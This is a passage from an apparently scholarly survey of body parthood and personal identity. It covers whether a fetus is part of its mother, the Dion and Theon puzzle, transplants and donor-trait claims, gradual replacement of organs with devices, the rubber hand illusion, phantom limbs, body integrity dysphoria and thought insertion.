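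Another argument relies on the principle that no organism, or other substance, can have as a part a second substance that could survive on its own. A fetus survives birth, so by this principle it is not part of the pregnant organism. Kingma replies with the example of a kidney that a surgeon removes, puts on ice and transplants. It certainly seems to be the same kidney throughout, and if it is, the principle is false. A defender of the principle has to say that the original kidney ceased to exist, and can then no longer assume that the fetus survives birth.

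Smith and Brogaard also argue that the fetus has a complete outer boundary of its own. The anatomy is evidence against this, because the umbilical cord joins the fetus to the placenta, which grows into the wall of the uterus.

Kingma's positive argument uses four tests that biologists often apply to decide where one organism ends. The first is whether something is in the internal environment that the organism keeps stable. The fetus is, and it relies on the pregnant animal for oxygen and temperature control. The second is whether the fetus and the pregnant animal work together. For instance, the pregnant animal's heart pumps more blood, and evolution has probably favoured this because it helps her reproduce. The third is physical continuity, which the placenta provides. The fourth is whether the immune system tolerates the thing, as it normally tolerates a fetus. Kingma doesn't treat any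 of these tests as necessary or sufficient. She claims only that there is a strong initial case for counting something as a part if it passes all four.

Olson objected that if a fetus counts as part of its mother's body, a tapeworm might count as part of its host's. A tapeworm lives inside its host, feeds through the host's metabolism and can hide from the immune system. Kingma answers that the host's body gains nothing from a tapeworm, whereas mammals' bodies have evolved to start pregnancies and sustain them. A fetus does compete with its mother for calcium and iron, but parts of the same body also compete, as muscles and gut do for oxygen. Having different genes from its mother doesn't stop a fetus from being part of her body either. Fetal cells can remain in a mother's body for decades after she gives birth, and two early embryos sometimes merge into a single animal with two sets of genes.

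These tests are better at showing that two things are joined than that one is part of the other. The Hensel twins have one continuous body, but nobody thinks that Abigail is part of Brittany. If the twins are two animals, they overlap. A fetus and its mother might also overlap, for example by sharing the placenta, without the whole fetus being part of her. Pregnancy is much less symmetrical than the twins' case, since the fetus depends on its mother for nearly everything, and this favours Kingma's view. Her arguments show that philosophers can't assume the tenant view, but overlap remains a serious alternative.

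The general accounts of bodily parthood don't settle the question. Kaiser lists reproduction among our characteristic behaviours, so her conditions seem to favour parthood. Francescotti thinks his second condition allows arguments on both sides.

Whether a fetus is part of its mother matters to animalists because most of them hold that each of us was once a fetus. On the tenant view, you were a fetus but never part of your mother, and birth only changed your location. According to *Lady Parts* (Kingma 2018), if fetuses are parts, then either a mammal begins to exist at birth or one mammal can be part of another. The first option would remove one of animalism's main attractions, since it implies that no human animal was ever a fetus. The second keeps that attraction but implies that you were once part of your mother. It also raises a new problem about minds, because a woman in late pregnancy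 would have two brains among her parts. If the fetus can feel anything, and an animal feels whatever goes on in any brain that is part of it, she would feel it too, and animalists would have to explain why she doesn't.

### Is every part of my body a part of me?

Even if Ruth's hip is part of her body, it may not be part of Ruth, depending on what she is. If she is a soul, no part of her body is part of her. If she consists of a soul and a body together, her hip may be part of her, but so is her soul, which is not part of her body. If she is a brain, she is one part of her body, and her hip is not part of her. People who think that her body constitutes her, as marble constitutes a statue, can accept any of the four accounts and decide separately which of the body's parts are also parts of her.

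Animalism seems to give the simplest answer, but only if the body and the animal are the same thing. For an animalist, Ruth is the animal, so her parts are whatever parts the animal has. If the Life Account is right about animals and Francescotti is right about bodies, the hip is part of Ruth's body but not part of the animal, and so not part of Ruth. By Leibniz's Law, she could not then be her body, because it would have a part that she lacks.

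Olson would not find this surprising, since he and van Inwagen doubt that philosophers' talk of "the body" is clear enough to be useful. Francescotti tries to answer them by saying that a body is the sum of its parts, as his account defines them. We might then know what the body in the hospital bed consists of, but we would still need to know what makes it Ruth's.

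## What happens to a person when organs are removed or replaced?

Ruth has lost a hip joint and received someone else's kidney, and almost everyone would say she survived both changes. But it is surprisingly hard to explain how anyone survives even losing a foot.

### Dion and Theon

In the third century BC, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a man named Dion and gave the name Theon to all of Dion except one foot. Theon is an overlapper, an object that shares most of a person's parts. Then a surgeon cuts off the foot. Baber (2024), in *The Puzzle of Dion and Theon Solved*, derives a contradiction from this story, which we can spell out in six steps:

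1. Before the operation, Dion has two feet and Theon has one. By Leibniz's Law, they are two things.
2. Dion survives, as people usually do when they lose a foot.
3. Theon survives too, because the surgeon removes nothing from Theon.
4. Afterwards, Dion and Theon are in exactly the same place and have all the same parts.
5. Two things can't be in the same place with all the same parts at the same time, so Dion and Theon are now one thing.
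6. But Dion once had two feet and Theon never did. By Leibniz's Law, they are still two things.

*Chrysippus' Puzzle about Identity* (Bowin, 2002) explains that Chrysippus was attacking an older argument. In a comedy by Epicharmus, a debtor points out to his creditor that adding or removing a pebble changes the number of pebbles. He argues that people likewise gain and lose matter all the time, so he is not the man who borrowed the money. Philosophers in Plato's Academy later revived this "Growing Argument", which assumes that a person's identity depends entirely on the matter they contain. On that assumption, Theon should survive and Dion should perish. Chrysippus replied that the man grieving over a lost foot must be Dion, since Theon never had that foot.

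Chrysippus therefore rejected the third step and concluded that Theon perishes. Philo, the ancient writer who preserved the puzzle, found this absurd, because nobody has cut anything off Theon. Burke (2004) defends Chrysippus with the doctrine that things belong to their kinds essentially. Theon was only part of a person, and what remains after the amputation is a person, so it can't be Theon. Burke also denies that overlappers think, even when they contain a brain. If he is right, we don't have to count Theon as a second thinker. But Philo's complaint is still a good one, because Theon perishes when a foot that was never part of it is removed, just as the no-branching rule makes a person's survival depend on events in another room.

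Van Inwagen rejects the first step. According to Baber, he holds that neither Theon nor the foot ever existed. This fits his view that only living things are made up of parts, but it means that you have no feet. In *How to Solve the Puzzle of Dion and Theon*, Carmichael offers a milder version in which people have hands, heads and feet but no "foot-complements" such as Theon. This is much easier to accept, because few people believe in foot-complements before they encounter them in philosophy. However, Carmichael's solution relies on Dion being an organism, and Baber points out that the same puzzle arises when objects such as tables lose parts.

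Many philosophers reject the fifth step and accept that two things can share one place and all their parts. Believers in constitution already say this about a statue and its marble. But the statue and the marble are different kinds of thing, while Dion and Theon both now seem to be one-footed men with working brains. It is hard to see why there wouldn't be two men there, each believing he is the only one.

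Temporal parts make the sharing less mysterious. On this view, Dion and Theon have different temporal parts before the operation and the same ones afterwards, like two roads that merge. This is Lewis's account of fission in reverse. The answer works for tables as well as people. Újvári, in *Esszencializmus és a szubsztanciák Cambridge-változása*, asks whether treating a living thing as a series of temporal parts threatens its unity. The view also leaves Theon with a brain before the operation, so it doesn't reduce the number of thinkers.

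Baber tries to avoid all these problems by arguing that what the names refer to changes. "The mayor" and "the baker" can refer to two people one year and to the same person the next, without two people having become one. If names work like this when things merge, "Dion is Theon" can be false before the operation and true after it. But we can still ask whether the object that "Theon" referred to before the operation still exists after it, and any answer seems to lead back to one of the other four.

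All of these answers let Dion survive, and they disagree only about what else existed besides him. If identity depended entirely on matter, Dion would cease to exist, but so would anyone who lost any matter at all, even by having a haircut.

### When a donated organ becomes the recipient's

While Ruth's new kidney was on ice between two operations, it took part in nobody's life. On the Life Account, it became part of her when her blood began to feed its cells. Kaiser and Yancey require a part to do something for the body, so if the kidney took a few days to start filtering, they would probably say it wasn't part of her until it did. Francescotti would probably count it as part of her from the start, because he accepts even adding to the body's mass as a contribution. The accounts hardly differ about when a donated heart becomes part of someone, because it has to start pumping almost at once.

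Ruth's immune system, however, will keep treating the kidney as foreign, so she will have to take drugs to prevent rejection for as long as the kidney lasts. *The Imaginary of the Transplanted Organ* (Guchet, 2024) describes the side effects of these drugs and the constant fear of rejection that many recipients live with. The kidney easily passes three of Kingma's four tests, but it passes the fourth, immune tolerance, only because of the drugs. Failing that test can't be decisive, though, because in type 1 diabetes the immune system attacks pancreatic cells that are plainly the patient's own.

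Some donor cells leave the donated organ. Medical Brief reports that scientists have found them circulating in recipients as long as two years after a transplant, and that it is unclear where they go. Biologists use the word "microchimerism" for a small population of cells with different DNA from the rest of the body. Shildrick (2022), in *Visceral Prostheses*, argues that microchimerism and transplants undermine the idea of a person as a bounded body with unique DNA. They do show that we can't use genes to find a person's boundary, but it doesn't follow that there is no boundary. If the donor's cells get nutrients from Ruth's blood and work alongside her own, the Life Account can count them as hers whatever DNA they carry.

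### Do heart recipients take on their donor's character?

Some recipients believe they have received more than tissue. Guchet quotes Claire Sylvia, who received a heart and lungs in 1988 and wrote that her sense of "I" had become "a kind of 'we'". *Changes in heart transplant recipients that parallel the personalities of their donors* (Pearsall, Schwartz and Russek, 2000) describes ten recipients who each seemed to share two to five characteristics with their donor. One, a professor who received the heart of a police officer shot in the face, dreamed of flashes of light and a burning face. Pearsall and colleagues thought drugs, stress and coincidence were probably not enough to explain such cases, and suggested that cells might store memories.

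Later studies give little support to the idea that transplant recipients take on their donors' traits. For *Biopsychosocial Effects of Donor Traits on Heart Transplant Recipients* (2024), Hou and colleagues interviewed 13 recipients in Taiwan and the families of their donors. They judged that five recipients had changed in two or more ways that resembled the donor, but they counted some very loose matches. For example, one recipient's appetite had fallen to about a third of what it was, and they counted this as a similarity even though his donor's widow said her husband had eaten about as much as other men his age. A personality questionnaire showed no significant change after the transplant and no significant correlation with the donors. The researchers had complete questionnaires for only 12 pairs, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

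In *Personality Changes Associated with Organ Transplants* (2024), Carter, Khoshnaw and colleagues compared 23 heart recipients with 24 recipients of other organs. Excluding physical changes, 91.3 per cent of the heart recipients and 87.5 per cent of the others reported a change in personality. If the heart carried personality, we would expect a larger difference. But Carter and colleagues recruited most participants through Facebook support groups for a study openly about personality change, so both figures are probably far too high. They also had no comparison group of patients who had survived other major surgery.

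An Austrian study from 1992 produced very different figures. Of the study's 47 heart recipients, 79 per cent reported no change in personality, 15 per cent reported changes that they didn't attribute to the donor, and 6 per cent, or three people, attributed changes to the new heart, according to *Post-Heart Transplant Changes and Perceived Donor-Recipient Correspondences* (Nigrelli, Lo Monaco and colleagues, 2026). Discover's *Flashback Friday* quotes a 45-year-old man in the study who had received a 17-year-old's heart and now loved playing loud music through headphones.

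The figures in a much larger survey fall between these two. In *My heart will go on*, Wahlers, Laskowski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 407 heart recipients from one German transplant centre. About a quarter agreed that they sometimes thought their personality had changed because of the new heart, but only 3 per cent said the heart felt foreign. German law keeps donors' identities secret, so recipients mostly have to imagine them. Among those who said how they thought their donor had died, 79 per cent assumed an accident, although traumatic brain injury accounts for only about 15 per cent of donor deaths in Germany. The survey had no control group or pre-transplant measurements, and only 41 per cent of the people contacted replied.

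The changes have plenty of ordinary explanations. Anti-rejection drugs can affect mood and appetite, a healthy heart gives people energy for new activities, and coming close to death can change anyone's priorities. Recipients may also pick up information about a donor and forget where they heard it, or remember only the ways they resemble the donor. Nigrelli and colleagues, who searched the literature in August 2026, found only seven studies with original data, of which only two had independent information about donors. They conclude that the evidence does not support any transfer of memory or personality. A good test would measure recipients before the operation, then compare them afterwards with their own donor and with other people's donors, to see how many matches arise by chance.

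Even if a heart did carry a few of the donor's tastes or memories, the recipient would not become the donor. Jane does not become Paul by acquiring a few of his memories, because thousands of other links still connect her to her own past. The reports of such transfers concern the characterization question, and they matter much less for Ruth than her lost year of memories does.

### Ten operations

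A donated kidney is living tissue. Suppose instead that surgeons gradually replace all of Ruth with inorganic devices, each of which does the work of the organ it replaces. They replace her brain last, in portions, so slowly that she keeps talking to them and notices nothing. The organism column in the table follows Olson and van Inwagen, who think that Ruth lasts as long as her biological life does.

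| Step | What surgeons replace | Organism view | Brain view | Continuity view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kidneys | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 2 | Heart | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 3 | Lungs | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 4 | Liver and digestive system | Survives, but devices now do much of the work of life | Survives | Survives |
| 5 | Everything else below the neck | Must choose: is a living head an organism? | Survives | Survives |
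| 6 | Everything in the head except the brain | Must choose: is a living brain an organism? | Survives | Survives |
| 7 | Brainstem and cerebellum | Does not survive | Survives, if the cerebrum is what counts | Survives |
| 8 | One cerebral hemisphere | Does not survive | Survives | Must choose: can a device carry on a mind? |
| 9 | Half of the other hemisphere | Does not survive | Must choose: does a brain have to be living tissue? | Depends on the choice at step 8 |
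| 10 | The rest of the brain | Does not survive | Depends on the choice at step 9 | Depends on the choice at step 8 |

If the Life Account is right, none of the devices becomes part of Ruth, so on the organism view she shrinks with each operation. After the sixth she is a brain inside a machine. Van Inwagen could accept this, since he counts a severed head as an organism. If Shewmon's patient shows that life depends more on the rest of the body than on the brain, Ruth has probably ceased to exist by step 5 or 6. On Olson's view she can't last beyond step 7, because he denies that a detached cerebrum is an organism. If an organism theorist instead accepted the devices as parts, Ruth would keep her size, but she would still need enough living tissue to be an animal.

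The brain view is easy to apply until the last two steps of the series. Ruth would survive step 8 even if the device did nothing, as patients who lose a hemisphere do. In the last two steps, her survival depends on what counts as a brain. If a brain has to be living tissue, Ruth ceases to exist during those steps, even though someone with her voice keeps talking to the surgeons. If a brain can be anything that gradually takes over the organ's work, she survives, but brain tissue is no longer what preserves her.

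People who hold the continuity view have to choose which causes of continuity count. Those who insist on the normal cause have to decide how much of the brain a person can lose. Those who accept any reliable cause can say that Ruth survives all ten steps. But both groups have to assume that the devices think and feel. If the devices only produce the right words, Ruth's mind is fading away and her behaviour doesn't show it.

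Even if no single small replacement could end Ruth's existence, it does not follow that she would survive them all, as Parfit's series of replaced cells shows. Whether there must be an exact point at which she stops existing is a separate question about vagueness.

### Could an animal stop being an animal?

Many people feel that Ruth could survive all ten steps if they were gradual enough. Baker treats this as a reason to reject animalism, because if Ruth could survive and no animal could, then Ruth isn't an animal. Francescotti (*Animalism with Psychology*, 2021) replies that Ruth may be an animal without having to remain one, much as most animalists think she may be a person without having to remain one.

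He wants a theory that fits four common beliefs: that we are animals, that we existed before we could think and could outlast our minds, that we go where our cerebrum goes if our mind goes with it, and that we could survive gradual inorganic replacement. Two earlier theories come close. Simon Langford proposed that either biological or psychological continuity is enough for us to persist when there is no branching, but this doesn't settle what happens to us if surgeons remove a working cerebrum and the body lives on without it. Madden proposed that we persist if enough of the capacities typical of human animals continue along the dominant path. But a body without a cerebrum can still digest, grow, sweat and fight infection, so it may keep more of these capacities than the cerebrum does.

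Francescotti's own theory has three conditions. If Ruth is a person now, something that exists at another time is Ruth if and only if:

1. It is physically continuous with her in a suitable way.
2. Nothing else at that time that is also suitably continuous with her has more continuity with the mental capacities that make her a person.
3. It has significantly more of the suitable physical continuity than anything else that meets the second condition.

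The fetus Ruth came from had none of these mental capacities, but neither did anything else that was physically continuous with her, so the fetus passes. The woman made of devices also passes if "suitable" continuity, a term Francescotti deliberately leaves open, doesn't require living tissue. His theory therefore shows that an animalist can consistently believe people survive inorganic replacement, but animalists who doubt that Ruth survives get no reason from it to change their minds.

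In another of Francescotti's cases, surgeons move your cerebrum into a different body and immediately put an exact duplicate in your head. If mental continuity doesn't need a causal link, the theory implies that you stay in your original body with the duplicate. Francescotti isn't sure what to think about this, but he says the theory could avoid it by requiring either a causal link or physical continuity in the part of the body that does the thinking.

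Olson objects that mixed theories of this kind can imply that a person jumps between her cerebrum and the rest of her body. Suppose surgeons remove Ruth's cerebrum, keep it working for an hour and then destroy it, while her body lives on. If mental continuity determines where a person goes whenever it is present, and physical continuity does so otherwise, Ruth goes with the cerebrum and returns to her body an hour later. Francescotti replies that his theory rules this out because the body is not physically continuous with the removed cerebrum.

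But his conditions compare only two times. If we compare Ruth before the operation with the body after the cerebrum is gone, the body seems to meet all three, since nothing else left has more of her mind. The conditions then imply both that Ruth is that body and that she isn't. He could probably fix this by requiring the conditions to hold at every moment in between.

Olson's objection about surgery that creates a new animal also applies here, because the living body left behind is no longer Ruth. Francescotti replies that two successive animals can have the same biological life, and that Olson's own view has the remnant-person problem. This reply is fair, but it leaves both theories equally strange.

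### When someone keeps the old parts

In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, a crew replaces a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals are left. This is much like Ruth's ten operations. In another version, someone collects the old planks and rebuilds the ship to the same design, so two ships have a claim to be the original. Baber answers that "the same ship" can mean either the same continuously repaired ship, which is the repaired one, or the same assembly of planks, which is the rebuilt one.

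Suppose Ruth's surgeons kept all her organs alive and put them back together after the tenth operation. A living woman wakes up with Ruth's face and brain. The woman made of devices is in the next bed, and both remember Ruth's childhood.

The organism view implies that Ruth's life ended during the operations, so its defenders have to decide whether the surgeons have restarted that life or begun a new one. The brain view favours the rebuilt woman if a brain has to be living tissue, and the woman made of devices if it doesn't. If continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch, neither woman is Ruth, though she would have survived if the surgeons had thrown her organs away. Under Francescotti's conditions, Ruth could be the woman made of devices until the surgeons finish rebuilding the other woman, who has far more of the original matter, and then be the rebuilt woman instead. Requiring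 the conditions to hold at every moment would prevent this jump too, and would favour the woman made of devices.

With ships, we can choose whichever meaning of "same ship" suits our purpose. A museum may want the original planks, while an insurer cares about the ship still at sea. But before the first operation, Ruth, like A in Williams's story, can't learn from a choice of words whether to fear what will happen to one of the two women.

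## Does a limb belong to someone because it feels like theirs?

Locke thought that a severed finger stops being part of us because we no longer feel what touches it. Later accounts of body parts are mostly based on what a part does or how it stays alive, rather than on feeling. Yet Ruth takes her arm to be hers because it feels like hers, without checking its blood supply.

Three facts normally go together: the arm is part of Ruth's body, it feels like her own, and she judges that it is her own. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont (2010), in *Embodiment, ownership and disownership*, separates the feeling, usually called the sense of ownership, from the judgement. People believe that their gall bladder is theirs, but their leg strikes them as theirs the way the ocean strikes them as blue. For any two of these facts, one can hold without the other.

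| Case | Part of the body? | Feels like one's own? | Judged to be one's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy leg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gall bladder | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rubber hand in a well-known illusion | No | To some degree, for some people | No |
| A hand that someone still feels after losing it | No | Yes | No, since they know it is gone |
| An arm that a stroke patient says is someone else's | Yes | Apparently not | No |
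| Another person's arm, seen and mistaken for one's own | No | No | Yes |

### The rubber hand illusion

In 1998, two psychologists seated ten people with their left arm on a table, hidden behind a screen. They placed a life-sized rubber left hand in full view and stroked both hands with small paintbrushes, matching the timing as closely as they could. After ten minutes, the participants described their experience and answered questions about nine possible effects. They seemed to feel the touch of the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. Eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own without prompting.

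In a second experiment, the psychologists tested whether the illusion also changes where people feel their hand to be. Participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the stroking, they pointed an average of 23 millimetres closer to the rubber hand than before. A comparison group, for whom the strokes on the real and rubber hands were slightly out of time, pointed 13 millimetres further away. The first group reported the illusion for 42 per cent of the stroking period and the comparison group for 7 per cent. Psychologists call the shift in felt position proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

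The feeling of ownership is weaker than these results may suggest. De Vignemont cites a study in which 131 people rated how much they agreed that the rubber hand felt like theirs, from −3 to +3. The average was only +0.4 after synchronous stroking and −1.2 after mistimed stroking. She adds that such ratings could reflect either the vividness of a feeling or confidence in a judgement. In an experiment she helped to run, drift appeared when people judged where their hand was, but not when they moved it or reached for it, so the rubber hand apparently does not replace the real one.

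### How much is suggestion?

Some people can have an experience because it was suggested to them, and feel that it happened by itself. Psychologists measure this ability with hypnotisability scales, although it doesn't require hypnosis. Lush, Botan and colleagues proposed in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion* (2020) that this ability could explain the rubber hand illusion at least in part. Two brushes moving in time make it fairly obvious what the experimenter hopes participants will feel, and suggestible people may produce that experience without realising it.

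Lush and colleagues tested 353 people. Each additional point on a five-point hypnotisability scale was associated with a rating of the illusion 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in these ratings, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in drift. The researchers also tried to change people's expectations by telling one group that mistimed strokes would produce the stronger illusion. Expectations did not shift as planned, so the experiment could not show that they cause the illusion.

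Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They measured the illusion as the difference between each participant's ratings after synchronous and mistimed strokes, and found no relation between this difference and suggestibility. Even the least suggestible quarter reported the illusion. Suggestibility predicted ratings equally well after synchronous and mistimed strokes, so suggestible people may simply give higher ratings to everything.

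In a published reply, Lush and Seth (2022) object that the comparison is unfair because people already expect synchronous strokes to have a stronger effect. Suggestible participants can meet that expectation by having the experience, and unsuggestible ones by giving the answer that seems to be wanted, so the difference in ratings would be the same for both. They also point out that participants agreed more readily that they felt touch on the rubber hand than that the hand felt like their own. Average agreement with the ownership statement was 0.7 out of 3, and their analysis predicted at least mild agreement only for the most suggestible 31 per cent.

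The best evidence against a pure suggestion account comes from timing. Ehrsson and colleagues cite experiments in which the illusion faded as the delay between the two strokes grew, and disappeared beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline with delays of up to half a second. It is hard to see why expectations would produce such a gradual decline, though Lush and Seth say that nobody has ruled this out. Mice are even less likely than people to guess what an experimenter wants, yet in *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, their pupils shifted further towards a threatened artificial limb, and for longer, when the earlier strokes had been synchronous. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson,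 2022) also attributes the illusion mainly to how the brain combines sight and touch.

These results make it likely that synchronous stroking really changes where people feel touch and where their hand seems to be. They are much weaker evidence that most people feel the rubber hand as their own, because the mice can't report whether the limb felt like theirs, and the human ratings of ownership are the ones most vulnerable to suggestion.

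### Phantom limbs and the brain's map of the body

Many people still feel an arm or leg after it has been amputated, even though they know it is gone. Some people with a phantom arm feel that they can move its fingers at will.

Neuroscientists long believed that the brain adjusts to the loss of a limb by redrawing its map of the body. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain that responds to touch and movement, has distinct areas for the hand, the lips and other body parts. Studies of monkeys, and later of human amputees, seemed to show that the lips or face took over the missing hand's area. But the human studies compared amputees with other people, so they couldn't show how any one person's map had changed.

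Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, followed three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each participant twice before surgery and again three and six months after it. One participant had another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. In the scanner, the participants tapped each finger, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the amputation, they tapped their phantom fingers instead. Muscles in what was left of the arm contracted as they did this, and attempting a movement activated the brain differently from imagining it, which shows that they weren't only imagining the taps.

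The maps hardly changed. The researchers trained a computer program on brain activity recorded before the amputation to identify which finger someone was moving. It could still identify phantom finger movements at every later scan, including the one after five years, although less accurately by then. Activity for the lips did not spread into the hand area. The maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. This fits with earlier evidence. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found that separate areas for the missing fingers last for decades.

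Schone and colleagues also explain how the older studies could have gone wrong. Researchers stimulated the remaining body parts and assigned each patch of cortex to whichever part produced the strongest response. Since they never tested the phantom hand, they could only assign its area to another body part. Three people are too few to show that no adult's map ever changes, and there is evidence of remapping in children. But their study removes much of the support for the claim that, in adults, the face normally takes over a lost hand's area of cortex.

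It also counts against the idea that a limb belongs to someone if their brain represents it as theirs. By that test, the participant who returned after five years would still have the missing hand.

### Disowned and unwanted limbs

Brain damage can have the reverse effect. A.R., a patient with damage to the right side of her brain, told an examiner that her left arm was her mother's. She said that she had found the arm in her bed and that it was warmer than hers. When the examiner asked where her own left arm was, she gestured vaguely in front of her (quoted from an earlier report in de Vignemont, 2007). This delusion is called somatoparaphrenia.

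Some of these patients feel pain in the limb they disown, and a few feel touch. In *Body Meets Self* (de Vignemont, Millière and Serrahima, 2020), an interview about her work, de Vignemont therefore argues that sensations in a limb are not enough to make it feel like one's own, and that there must be a further feeling, which these patients lack and the rest of us have. Some philosophers deny that there is such a feeling. They say that we feel a leg's warmth and position but know, rather than feel, that it is ours.

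Her interviewers, Raphaël Millière and Carlota Serrahima, suggest that the patients may instead have an extra feeling of strangeness. Most of the patients are also partly paralysed and numb, so their experience differs from other people's in many ways. De Vignemont accepts that no single case can settle the matter, and claims only that a feeling of ownership easily explains a whole range of cases. Her hypothesis is reasonable, and the fact that healthy people rarely notice such a feeling is only weak evidence against it, because people rarely notice anything that is always there.

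People with body integrity dysphoria want to lose a healthy limb or become paralysed, and have usually wanted this since childhood. Older names for the condition include body integrity identity disorder and xenomelia. For *Desire for amputation of a limb* (2005), the psychiatrist Michael First interviewed 52 people who wanted an amputation. None was delusional. Nine had already lost an arm or leg, two-thirds of them by life-threatening methods. The most common reason they gave for wanting an amputation was that it would make their body match their true self.

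Only 13 per cent of First's participants said the limb didn't feel like their own, according to early survey figures in Bioethics Today's *Amputee Wannabes*. By comparison, 63 per cent wanted to restore their "true identity", and 37 per cent said the limb "felt different". One participant felt complete without his left leg and "over-complete" with it.

Other researchers give the feeling of disownership a larger role. Van Dijk, van Wingen and colleagues (2013) say in *Neural Basis of Limb Ownership in Individuals with Body Integrity Identity Disorder* that people with the condition do not feel that the limb is theirs. Brugger, Lenggenhager and Giummarra (2013) find in *Xenomelia* that complaints of a vague "non-belonging" or of being over-complete are more common than complaints of odd physical sensations. These descriptions overlap, so the percentage probably depends a good deal on how researchers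 ask the question. But even when the limb feels wrong, people with the condition usually know that it is theirs. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes a group who had strange sensations in the limb but no delusion about it.

In *Body Integrity Identity Disorder*, Blom, Hennekam and Denys (2012) surveyed 54 people with the condition. Forty-four per cent said the body part felt different inside. All 54 mainly wanted to feel complete or satisfied inside, but this result was unanimous partly because the researchers had excluded four people with other motives. All seven who had an amputation said it helped. On average, they rated how much the condition disrupted their work at 1.6 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the others. Seven volunteers can't show how often amputation helps, since people who regretted it might not have joined the survey.

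The cause of body integrity dysphoria is uncertain. The 22 experts surveyed in Kasten's *Body Integrity Dysphoria (BID)* (2025) considered faulty connections in the nervous system the most likely explanation. Brain scans have shown differences in areas that deal with the body, but Brugger and colleagues point out that decades of hostility towards a limb could also change the brain.

### Can a prosthesis feel like part of someone?

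Some prosthesis users say they can feel things touching the device without looking. De Vignemont also cites a study in which users overestimated the length of what remained of their arm, as if the brain had included part of the prosthesis. She calls an object "embodied" if the brain processes some of its properties in the same way as it processes the body's. Embodiment is necessary for a feeling of ownership but doesn't guarantee it, because a tool can be embodied and still feel like a tool.

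Some prosthetics researchers use "embodiment" to mean that the brain's representation of the body has come to include the device, and others use it to mean that the user experiences the device as part of their body. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* (Zbinden, Lendaro and Ortiz-Catalan, 2022) recommends the second meaning and divides it into a sense of ownership and a sense of agency, which is the experience of being the one who moves the device. Ownership and agency usually strengthen each other, though experimenters can partly separate them.

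Researchers can ask users about ownership directly, or they can measure it indirectly through drift or how much the skin sweats when something threatens the device. They can also check whether a phantom limb that feels too short returns to its normal length. Suggestion may affect questionnaire answers, and Lush and Seth argue that it may also affect drift and sweating, because people expect the results that experimenters usually get. Zbinden and colleagues recommend testing devices in conditions close to daily life, because a prosthesis, unlike a rubber hand lying on a table, has to move when its user wants it to.

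The evidence makes it plausible that a prosthesis can come to feel like part of someone, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that users need the feeling. Zbinden and colleagues say it is unfounded to claim that people must embody a prosthesis to accept it, and someone may be happy with a device that feels like a good tool.

### What the feeling can establish

The feeling that a limb is yours is normally good evidence that it is. If you feel that your legs are crossed, you may be wrong about their position, but you can hardly wonder whose legs they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) explains that some philosophers infer from this that the self is a bodily thing, while others doubt that how we know ourselves can show what we are.

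People who doubt that feeling a limb makes it yours can imagine that your nerves are connected to another person's legs as well as your own. You would feel her legs cross, but she would still stand on them and her heart would still supply them with blood. Someone could insist that the two of you now share the legs, but the nerve connection would make this plausible, not the feeling. Feeling a limb is reliable evidence that it is yours because our nerves normally connect us to only one body. Not feeling a body part is much weaker evidence that it isn't yours, since people don't feel a healthy gall bladder.

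If feeling that a limb is one's own were enough to make it so, a rubber hand could become part of a person for ten minutes, and the feeling would not be an illusion. Requiring the feeling to last would exclude the rubber hand, but not a phantom hand that someone has felt for twenty years. Making the feeling necessary has an equally strange result, because A.R.'s arm would have stopped being hers after her stroke, even though it was still attached to her and warm.

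A defender of this view could say that only the feelings of someone with a healthy brain count. But one reason we call A.R.'s brain unhealthy is that she is wrong about which limbs are hers, and she can be wrong about this only if something other than her feelings determines which limbs are hers.

A more modest view is that feeling decides only the cases that biology leaves open, such as an artificial leg. This avoids the problem of A.R.'s arm, but it still requires a reason why feeling should determine whether the leg is part of someone, and not just what the leg is like to live with. David Kovacs, who discusses unwanted limbs, looks for a reason in how people think of themselves. That is a different theory, because what people think about a limb can differ from how it feels to them.

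Any theory that lets people's attitudes towards their limbs set their boundaries must also account for changes in those attitudes. Fifteen of the 54 people in Blom and colleagues' survey said they had previously wanted to change a different part of their body, and Brugger and colleagues mention someone whose wish moved from the left leg to the right. It is very hard to believe that his left leg then became part of him again and his right leg stopped being part of him. More plausibly, both legs were his throughout, and his picture of the body he ought to have changed.

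## Which thoughts and desires are a person's own?

A.R. insisted that her left arm was her mother's. Some people make similar claims about their thoughts. The psychologist Christopher Frith quotes a patient with schizophrenia who complained that thoughts such as "Kill God" came into their mind from outside. "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't," the patient said. According to the patient, the thoughts came from a man called Chris and belonged to him.

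Psychiatrists call this thought insertion. *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?* (Billon, 2011) reports that about one in five people with schizophrenia experience it at some time. They don't all describe it as Frith's patient does. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi, in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, mention a woman who had thoughts about death that were not her own but could never work out whose they were. Another patient denied that anyone put thoughts into his head, probably because the alien thoughts were simply there. Hoerl, in *On Thought Insertion*, quotes a woman who said that her own thoughts "might say the same thing" but felt different. Patients are usually more certain that the thoughts are not theirs than about whose they are, so a theory mainly has to explain why patients deny that the thoughts are their own.

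### Why the reports are puzzling

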